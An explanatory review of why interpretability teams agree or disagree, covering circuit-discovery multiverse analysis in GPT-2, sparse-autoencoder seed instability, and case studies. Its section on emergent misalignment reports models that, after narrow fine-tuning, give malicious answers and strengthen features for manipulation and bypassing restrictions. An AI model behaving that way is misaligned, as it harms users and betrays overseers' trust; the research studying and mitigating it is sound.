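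Passing a random-network control shows only that a method responds to something the network learned, which may be a feature that accompanies sentiment in the examples, such as informal wording. The ideal control would be a network that had learned everything except a sentiment direction, but nobody knows how to make one. Researchers can come closer by shuffling the labels, randomising only one part of the network, or using a copy from midway through training, each of which tests a different rival explanation.

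### When several explanations fit

Teams can also disagree, or agree on something false, even when every measurement is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two ways this happens. One is underspecification, where the data fit several explanations equally well. This mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that remove or replace parts of a network.

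As an example of underspecification, suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1) on every favourable review in a data set and (0, 0) on every unfavourable one. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all classify the reviews perfectly. Two teams could report the first two, which are perpendicular, without either making a mistake. If both teams use the common penalty on large weights, they will agree on (0.5, 0.5), but only because of the penalty. A review on which the neurons differ, such as one with activations of (1, 0), could show which neuron follows sentiment, whereas adding more reviews at (1, 1) could not.

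Suppose an output is overdetermined because attention heads A and B both find the right answer and a later layer needs only one of them. If one team removes A and another removes B, neither sees any change in the output, so they may wrongly agree that neither head matters. Two other teams might instead look for a small circuit that is enough by itself. One would publish A and the other B, and both circuits would work. Researchers have found that when they disable one component of a real language model, others can compensate, which they call the hydra effect. Removing A and B together would expose the redundancy in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which combinations to try.

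Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the extent of the problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. In every case several explanations passed the usual tests. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of one network. Large models may be less ambiguous in some respects because they have more varied behaviour to explain, but they also have far more components to combine.

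Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting the explanations they allow, for instance to simple probes, and can reduce overdetermination by trying more kinds of intervention. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one, because the circuit containing only A is as small as the one containing only B. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits. If the two teams had done so, both would have listed A and B, and their results would not have looked like a failed replication.

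## One model, many analyses: how far results depend on the analyst's choices

Two teams can disagree about a network because several explanations fit it or because they set up their analyses differently. In a 2020 study that measured the effect of such choices in brain research, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team was asked nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to some feature of the task. According to *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, every team processed the data differently, and the teams disagreed widely on most of the questions.

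*Go Figure*, an article about how neuroscientists present their images, points out that the teams agreed much more before they turned their results into yes-or-no answers. The full maps of brain activity from a large group of teams correlated strongly. If the cut-off for "active" is 3.1, for example, the nearly equal scores 3.0 and 3.2 give opposite answers.

A single team can study this problem by running every defensible combination of choices and counting how often the conclusion changes. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed this method, called multiverse analysis, for psychology in 2016. Three choices with four options each already give 64 analyses. The method assumes that all the analyses are correct, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states. It can therefore show how much the choices matter, but not which are best.

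### A multiverse for one circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied multiverse analysis to the search for a circuit in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale's graph of the model has 32,491 edges between components. To find a circuit, an analyst estimates how much the output depends on each edge, usually by asking what would happen if its normal signal were replaced with something else (ablation). The analyst then keeps the edges that matter most.

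Mahale varied seven choices: how to score the edges, what to replace their signals with, which altered sentences to take the replacements from, how to measure the circuit's performance, what performance to require, how to word the prompts, and which random sample of prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations of options, or specifications. No circuit met the required performance in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

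A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Each claim described the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. Two specifications picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. If all nine possible claims had been equally common, the figure would have been 88.9%. The most common claim, produced by 41.1% of the specifications, was that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. An analyst could therefore defend either of two contradictory accounts of where GPT-2 does this task.

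No single choice explained all the disagreement. If all analysts had measured performance the same way, claims would still have differed in 59.4% of pairs, and fixing any one of the other choices left the figure above 70%. The random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right and found that the circuits were not interchangeable. If they had carried out the same computation, it would matter less which edges an analyst reported. Two circuits gave the same verdict on about 60% of sentences, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

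### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, counting the edges in both circuits as a fraction of the edges in either. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit wholly inside a 10,000-edge one shares only 0.1% of their edges. With this mix of sizes, the median would have been only 5% even if every larger circuit had contained every smaller one. The average is more informative. Pairs shared 14% of their edges on average, and the most they could have shared, given their sizes, was about 29%.

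Size also affects the claims, since each claim includes a size class. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27.5% of pairs. That average includes the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same claim. Among equal-sized circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, the claims differed in about 45% of pairs.

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the random circuits seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with claims that differed in 67.7% of pairs, because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component of the model and so always gives the same claim. At fixed size, the discovered circuits were more consistent, differing in 27.5% of pairs compared with 42.3% for random ones. The discovered circuits' advantage came from the small circuits. With ten edges, claims from random circuits differed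 73% of the time, since the edges can fall mostly in any part of the model, compared with 45% for discovered circuits, whose edges tended to fall in some layers more than others. The discovery methods therefore do detect something about GPT-2, but too little to settle where it does the task.

These results cover one model, one task and one software library, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The surviving specifications are also unbalanced. Just over half measure performance by comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit degrades the behaviour), because nearly all circuits passed on that measure and most failed on the others. Real analysts don't pick settings at random from a grid, so 73.2% is not the chance that two published studies would disagree. Mahale also compared circuits after applying the cut-off that determined which edges to keep. The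 underlying edge scores may agree better, as the brain maps did.

### Analysts who ask different questions

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested a well-known circuit for a name-prediction task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small and scored at 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to well over 100%. Replacing signals with those from another sentence, instead of with an average, tended to lower it.

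Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the results. Suppose that on two sentences the full model scores the right name 4 and 0.1 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 3 and 0.5 points above. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 85%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely bad scores on single sentences usually come from a small denominator, like the 0.1 here, and seldom mean that the circuit has missed something important.

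Some of the variation arises because different kinds of ablation answer different questions about a model. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs instead of training. One of these computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. In that model, one edge carries information about each character's position. If an analyst replaces its signal with zeros, the model loses the positions and fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. If the analyst swaps in the signal from another text, the edge seems unnecessary because the positions are unchanged. Both results are correct for the kind of ablation used. When the search and the reference answer used the same kind, all three search algorithms that Miller and colleagues tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

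Some of the disagreement in Mahale's grid may be of this kind. When attention heads are redundant, measuring what a circuit can do alone should favour different circuits than measuring what the model loses without it.

The model itself may also work differently on different sentences. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each sentence separately, in tasks such as subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with almost no overlap between the groups. Two teams that use different patterns *should* then report different circuits. A team that averages over all patterns may describe a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

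### Noise, and explanations that fit equally well

Circuits also change when only the sample of data varies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled each data set 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each sample. On average, 56% of the edges that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. For two circuits of 100 edges each, that means about 72 edges in common. The effect of a single edge varied considerably from one input to the next, and the fast approximations that most researchers use made this variation larger relative to the average effect. An edge near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit depending on which inputs are sampled.

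Changing the settings had a larger effect. In a version of Llama with a billion parameters, some settings produced circuits that shared only 7–9% of their edges with the most typical circuit. The 7% comes from the task with names, where none of the circuits matched the model's answer on more than 31% of inputs, so low overlap is hardly surprising. The 9% comes from the task of naming a later year than the one in the prompt, and it is more worrying because both circuits matched the model on about 80% of inputs. One had 10 edges and the other 28, and they had only 3 in common.

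Better methods can reduce the noise. The standard method scores an edge by changing the input gradually from one sentence to another and averaging the edge's influence on the output over all the steps. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how far the edge's signal moved during that step. With this change, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

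More data would not help analysts choose between explanations that all fit perfectly. In earlier work, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function without error. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. Larger networks had more. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Nobody has made such a count for a language model. If two teams agreed on one of those 45,000 explanations, the data alone could not have led them to it, and they would also have needed a shared preference, such as for particular gates.

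### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a sparse autoencoder starts training. If the autoencoder's dictionary listed the features that a model really has, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order with different seeds. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this measure, 42% of the entries were shared in Pythia-160M, but only 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries.

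Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear descriptions, so a team that trains only one autoencoder probably misses features that another team would find and could explain.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated that about 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing unstable entries did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable entries to allow for their being active less often.

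Taken together, the unstable entries covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. The runs may have described the same region using different directions, as two people might draw different axes on the same map. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but an entry for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two teams could therefore find the same region even if they disagreed about every feature in it.

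The share of stable entries varies so much with the autoencoder's design, even within each study, that no single figure can describe the stability of sparse autoencoders. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70M at each of three settings and called an entry stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries at that setting. When the autoencoder used 64 entries at a time, 64% were stable, compared with 56% when it used 128 and 3% when it used 256. An older design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones, but rebuilt the activations less accurately. The two studies used the same rule for a match, but their percentages are not directly comparable, because Lim and colleagues required a match in two other runs and Gerasimov and colleagues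 required one in at least 95% of a larger number.

Researchers may not need to train many dictionaries to find the stable entries. Given one stable and one unstable entry, Lim and colleagues could tell which was which 87% of the time, using six simple measurements on a single dictionary. The best single clue was that stable entries had close neighbours in the dictionary. The researchers had expected the opposite, that every run would have to find the isolated entries.

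A shared seed can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that used a public collection of autoencoders to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google's researchers told them that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which someone reading only the published results would have had no reason to suspect. Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

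### Proposed standards for agreement

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if it shares, on average, at least 80% of its edges with circuits from 100 or more resampled data sets. They measured 56%, well below that threshold. The standard tests only whether a circuit depends on which data were sampled, so a circuit could meet it and still depend on a particular choice of ablation.

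*Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online scheme for grading claims about mechanisms, sets stricter requirements. The scheme's second-highest grade, "triangulated", requires at least two methods whose assumptions don't overlap. Researchers must state those assumptions, measure how far the methods' circuits overlap, and identify the robust core, the part that all the methods find. They must also test the claim on other data or model sizes, and confirm at least two predictions by different methods. Running one method with different settings counts only as replication. A claim loses the grade if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption.

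By this standard, no amount of agreement within Mahale's grid would count as triangulation, because all the specifications use closely related methods from one library. The robust core of all 7,561 circuits would be tiny, since it can't have more edges than the smallest circuit, which has 10. Features that reappear across seeds would not count as triangulated either until a different method, such as steering, confirmed them.

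The scheme is harder to apply than it looks. *Verdict Tier 4* names the core of Wang and colleagues' circuit as a likely candidate, because their manual analysis and two automatic methods agree on it. But all three rely on ablation or an approximation to it, and under the scheme, variants of ablation are closer to replication than to triangulation. So the core qualifies only if the manual analysis included enough evidence of another kind, such as which words the attention heads attend to. The scheme's model example, a claim about heads that copy repeated text, draws on more varied evidence. The example's reported overlap of 72% would fall below the scheme's 80% threshold, though the two numbers measure different things.

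Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also uses "triangulation", but for a different test. A circuit passes only if, in every language tested, ablating it damages the behaviour and pasting in its activations from a sentence with a different meaning changes the output to match. Pasting in activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language should change almost nothing. A circuit's score is the share of these interventions that turn out as predicted, and its lowest score in any language must reach the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80%, a circuit that scores 98% in English and 60% in German fails.

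Long sets the pass mark by running the test on placebo circuits, such as random ones or ones that only detect which language a text is in. This gives the test a known false positive rate. If, for example, 5% of placebos and 60% of genuine mechanisms pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 12. Nobody knows the pass rate for genuine mechanisms yet, because the rule is a proposal without experimental results.

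If adapted to the "exclusive or" task, the rule would reject many of the network's 45,000 explanations, because a circuit isn't necessary when the network can compute the function without it. Several overlapping circuits might still pass, and Long acknowledges that the rule does not guarantee a unique answer. The test could also be run across sentence patterns instead of languages. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a single fixed circuit for verb agreement would then fail. But Long allows a different circuit in each language as long as the effects match, so a family of circuits, one for each pattern, might pass. That seems right if the model uses different parts for different sentences, though the claim is then less simple than "the circuit for verb agreement".

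### Shared defaults and deliberate variation

When defensible choices lead to such different results, a shared default setting is often a good explanation for agreement between two published analyses. Two specifications picked at random from Mahale's grid give the same claim only 27% of the time, whereas two analysts who use the same settings on the same prompts will always give the same claim. Agreement is therefore about 3.7 times as likely if the analysts used the same settings. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of this should raise it to 79% after seeing them agree. Reading the two methods sections would be an easier way to find out, but papers don't always report every setting, as the Gemma autoencoders show.

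Agreement is much stronger evidence when it holds across choices that researchers have deliberately varied, because those choices cannot explain it. The evidence is strongest when they vary the choices known to change the answer. In Mahale's grid, a claim that held across all the performance measures would be better supported than one that held across a hundred prompt samples, because the choice of sample hardly affected the results.

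The claim must also be one that could have failed. All of Mahale's circuits with 5,000 edges or more led to the same claim whatever the other settings, but so did random circuits of that size. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 meet this requirement better. When they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although descriptions of the features still scored well. Reappearance across seeds is therefore evidence of something GPT-2 learned. But all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same text in the same order, so it is not yet known how many of those features would reappear if the data changed.

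## Several teams on the same behaviour: three cases

Separate teams also vary their choices, but usually nobody plans the variation, so readers have to work out afterwards what the teams had in common. Readers can do this for three behaviours that several teams have studied. Teams largely agreed about what happens inside a language model that turns malicious after narrow training, disagreed about how small networks multiply, and have revised an early account of how language models learn from examples in a prompt.

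### Directions for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's team found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

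Within months, three groups reported directions that control the behaviour. Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on bad medical advice and found a direction by taking the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf, removing that direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

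In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked out the 1,000 entries whose activity rose most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest entry is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Its activity rose more in every misaligned model they compared than in any aligned one.

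Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, started with models that had not been made malicious. They instructed a model to be evil or kind and called the difference between its activations in the two cases a persona vector. When they later fine-tuned the model on harmful data, its activations moved along this vector.

| | Soligo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
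|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Source of the direction | Misaligned and aligned answers | Autoencoder entries that became more active | Instructions to be evil or kind |
| Needs a misaligned model? | Yes | Yes | No |

The persona vector result adds the most to the agreement, because Chen's team could have found that fine-tuning moved the model in a different direction. The teams also used models from different companies, so a quirk of one model can't explain all three results.

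But all three teams looked for directions and used language models to judge the answers. Language models also wrote most of the training data. OpenAI's researchers took their 44 test questions from Betley's team, cited Soligo's result to support their own approach, and thanked several Anthropic researchers for comments. They also thanked Owain Evans, who co-wrote both Betley's paper and Chen's. The laboratories seem to have been discussing and building on each other's work rather than making three separate discoveries.

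### Whether the directions are the same

Researchers can't directly compare a direction in GPT-4o with one in Qwen, so they have to run two methods on one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) did this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that researchers train on two models at once, here the original and the fine-tuned one. The dictionary entry that best controlled misalignment was also the closest of all the entries to a persona vector built by Chen's method, but their cosine similarity was only 0.171.

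The cosine of 0.171 is about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in that model, so the match is not due to chance. But it also means that the persona vector accounts for only 3% of the entry's squared length. The entry was just as close to a "refusal" persona, at 0.175, so the resemblance may not be specific to evil.

A stronger challenge concerns the training data. Soligo's team had found cosines above 0.8, in nearly every layer, between directions from models fine-tuned on different data sets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the usual medical, financial and sports data sets all consist of people asking for advice. In the model Olmo, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. They then rewrote the bad medical advice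 as short programs with the same content. In a Qwen model, the direction from this version had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair one model by removing a misalignment direction found in another. Olmo fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is one pair of models with a low starting rate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single misalignment direction common to every data set.

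Nadaf's results seem to suggest the opposite. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with an instruction saying the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction saying the speaker was careful. For each of four subjects, including code, the differences in activations lay in a small subspace, and the four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed the shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared part to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

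The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Nadaf compared *instructed* characters across subjects, whereas Li and colleagues compared what fine-tuning did to models. A model could represent a reckless speaker similarly in medicine and in code even if training on insecure code mostly changes something else. Large overlap also isn't specific to character, since the writing-style subspaces that Nadaf built in the same way as a check overlapped even more. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the removal may have taken away its ability to play any bad character.

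Most of these experiments also share a training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misalignment-persona direction, while training all the weights moved them away from it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples appeared to cure the behaviour quickly, but that this result depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Its internal measurements gave only limited evidence of a stable signature.

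Some later agreement is real but narrow. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how far they pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five every time. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head doing so would be less than one in a thousand. Restoring the original output of each version's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, though only from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. But all three versions began as the same model, and the researchers defined the misalignment direction in each with the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical version had written. The shared heads are therefore good evidence only about that model and that kind of advice.

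*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) varied the model instead, repeating OpenAI's kind of comparison on four open models. In all four, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. These resemble the features on OpenAI's list, which also included several for sarcasm. The study is close to a replication because it used the same method, but its results make it unlikely that OpenAI's finding was peculiar to GPT-4o.

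Agreement that a direction controls the behaviour also doesn't explain why narrow training activates it. OpenAI's researchers proposed that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, explains the effect without characters. It proposes that features overlap, so strengthening the one that the training data calls for also strengthens harmful features nearby. Both accounts predict that steering will work. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that best restored good behaviour was one that had become less active during fine-tuning, rather than the toxic persona. It reminded the researchers of ChatGPT's usual tone. A fine-tuned model may therefore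 be losing one character as much as gaining another.

The agreement supports the claim that, in several models, researchers can find a direction that strongly affects emergent misalignment. It gives much weaker support to the claim that each model has only one such direction, and Li's results with insecure code count against that second claim.

### Two algorithms for multiplying shuffles

The second behaviour, multiplication in a mathematical group, is far simpler, and researchers know the right answer to every question. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six ways to shuffle three cards. Multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers train a small network on part of a group's multiplication table and study how it fills in the rest.

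Suppose shuffle *b* swaps the first two cards, and shuffle *a* then moves every card one place to the right, with the last going to the front. The card in position 1 goes to position 2 and then to 3. The card in position 2 goes to 1 and then back to 2. The card in position 3 stays there and then goes to 1. The product *ab* therefore swaps the first and third cards.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks solve such problems with matrices. The six shuffles correspond to the six ways to rotate or flip an equilateral triangle onto itself, and each of these is a 2 × 2 matrix M. The network would turn *a* and *b* into matrices and multiply them, which gives the matrix for *ab*. It would then score each possible answer *c* by

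trace[M(ab)M(c)⁻¹],

where the trace is the sum of the two numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The right answer scores 2. In the example, the other two swaps score −1, and the three shuffles that correspond to rotations score 0.

In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks that had learned to multiply shuffles of five and six items, and reported a different algorithm. It relies on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. With three cards, for example, the two shuffles that move the card in position 1 to position 2 form one such block. If *b* is in that block and *a* is in the block that moves position 2 to position 3, then *ab* must move position 1 to position 3. Only two shuffles do that, and tracking the card in position 2 as well identifies the right one.

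These two methods can produce identical outputs. Suppose a network gives each answer *c* one vote for every card that *c* and *ab* send to the same place. The right answer gets 3 votes, the other two swaps get none, and the remaining three shuffles get 1 each. Every total is one more than the trace score, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change a network's prediction. Researchers therefore can't tell the two algorithms apart by measuring outputs and have to look at what the neurons compute before the output.

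Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, re-examined networks with one hidden layer and found structure that both teams had missed. The networks were approximately equivariant in each input, which means that applying a shuffle to an input rearranges the output scores to match. For example, if we follow *a* with an extra shuffle *g*, the score for *c* should move to the answer "*c* followed by *g*".

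Wu and colleagues then used formal verification to test the explanations. For shuffles of five cards there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can measure a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. Someone with a good explanation of how the network works should be able to prove that it gets most answers right without running every case. Their explanation led to a proof that ran about three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

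The test is demanding because a vague explanation fails it even if every sentence in it is true, so failing doesn't show that an explanation is false. The earlier accounts may have left out a step that the proof needs, such as how neurons that can't multiply two numbers exactly can approximate the product. The new account is also incomplete, because more than half of the networks did not get the 95% guarantee. A first draft was titled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), but the published abstract describes the paper only as "a step towards unifying" the earlier work.

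The comparison therefore showed that neither original explanation was sufficient, but it did not decide between matrices and cosets. The argument has continued on the forum LessWrong, where *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* reports a "clean" case against any advantage for cosets in a one-layer transformer. Wu's team verified a different kind of network, so both results could hold.

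The disagreement was useful. If Stander's team had also reported matrices, two papers would have agreed on an explanation too incomplete to prove anything about the networks' accuracy, and fewer people would have had a reason to check it.

### Induction heads and learning from a prompt

Language models often predict text better when they have more preceding text, and they can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that much in-context learning comes from induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, the head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

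Olsson's team offered six arguments linking induction heads to in-context learning. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. Single-layer models, which normally can't form these heads, showed no such improvement until the team changed their design so that they could. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The team also found induction heads that did more than copy, such as one that matched words across languages, and explained how the copying mechanism might extend to these cases. Finally, large models resembled small ones in the respects the team could measure.

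These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, and several could easily have failed. But the arguments from timing, the change of design and the removal experiments all use the same measure of in-context learning, which is the model's average error on the 500th token of a text minus its average error on the 50th. The score is more negative when a model gains more from the extra text.

This score doesn't distinguish between ways of using the extra text. Suppose that 80% of the improvement between the two positions comes from repeated names and phrases. Heads that only copy could then account for most of the score. The score would improve when these heads formed, improve earlier if they formed earlier, and worsen when researchers removed them. All three experiments would agree, correctly, that the heads improve the score. But copying can't complete a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small,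 fast:", because the answer, "slow", doesn't appear in the prompt.

In Claveau and Grenier's model, the experiments tested one consequence of the wider claim several times. Suppose removing induction heads would worsen the score 95% of the time if the heads drive in-context learning in general, and 80% of the time if they drive only copying. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed about 1.2, however many experiments use the score.

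Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested the wider claim in 2025 by measuring accuracy on tasks with a few examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Eric Todd and colleagues had described earlier. If researchers average the output of function-vector heads over many prompts about opposites and add it to a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer with an opposite, so these heads seem to carry the task itself rather than a particular word.

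In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads scored highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so an experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may also remove function-vector heads. When they left these overlapping heads in place, removing the other induction heads reduced accuracy much less. Removing heads also affected few-shot accuracy and the older score differently.

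This changed the scope of the 2022 finding more than its substance. Olsson's team had described their evidence for large models as weaker and mostly correlational. Their timing argument may also be partly right about few-shot learning, since Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. Models may need induction heads to acquire the ability, even if they later rely on other heads to use it.

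The narrower claim about copying is still one of the best supported in the field. The model example in *Verdict Tier 4* covers only this claim, and only for two named heads in GPT-2 small on sequences with repeated parts. Nothing in the later work counts against it. The problem came from using "in-context learning" to mean both the score and the general ability.

### When two explanations are one finding

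In all three cases, people had to decide whether two reports described the same thing. Teams can describe the same mechanism in ways that seem to conflict, as happened with networks that add numbers on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. One team described a "clock" algorithm, which multiplies positions on a circle to add their angles, and another described a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two positions and works from the midpoint. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* compared the shapes that activations form in both kinds of network and concluded that the two algorithms are versions of one mechanism, and that both kinds of network contain elements of each.

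Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general definition in which two explanations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Nobody can inspect every possible network, so they estimate equivalence using variants, which they make by altering the parts of a network that don't matter for the task. These changes should leave the correct explanation unchanged. To compare two networks, they check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. If the two networks work in the same way, each result should be equally common.

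The score is 1 when the comparison comes out even and 0 when a network always resembles its own variant more. Sun and Toneva tested the method on programs they had written themselves, which check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Variants of the same program scored high, while sorting and counting programs scored 0.01 against each other. On the name-completion task in real models, GPT-2 models paired with Pythia models scored 0.13 on average, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier work that found a different circuit in each family.

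Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. The sorting programs, which differ in detail, averaged 0.43. But Sun and Toneva got 0.48 when they compared two different tasks in GPT-2, ordinary next-word prediction and labelling parts of speech. The method also requires the analyst to identify which parts of a network don't matter, and the result depends on the choice of ablation.

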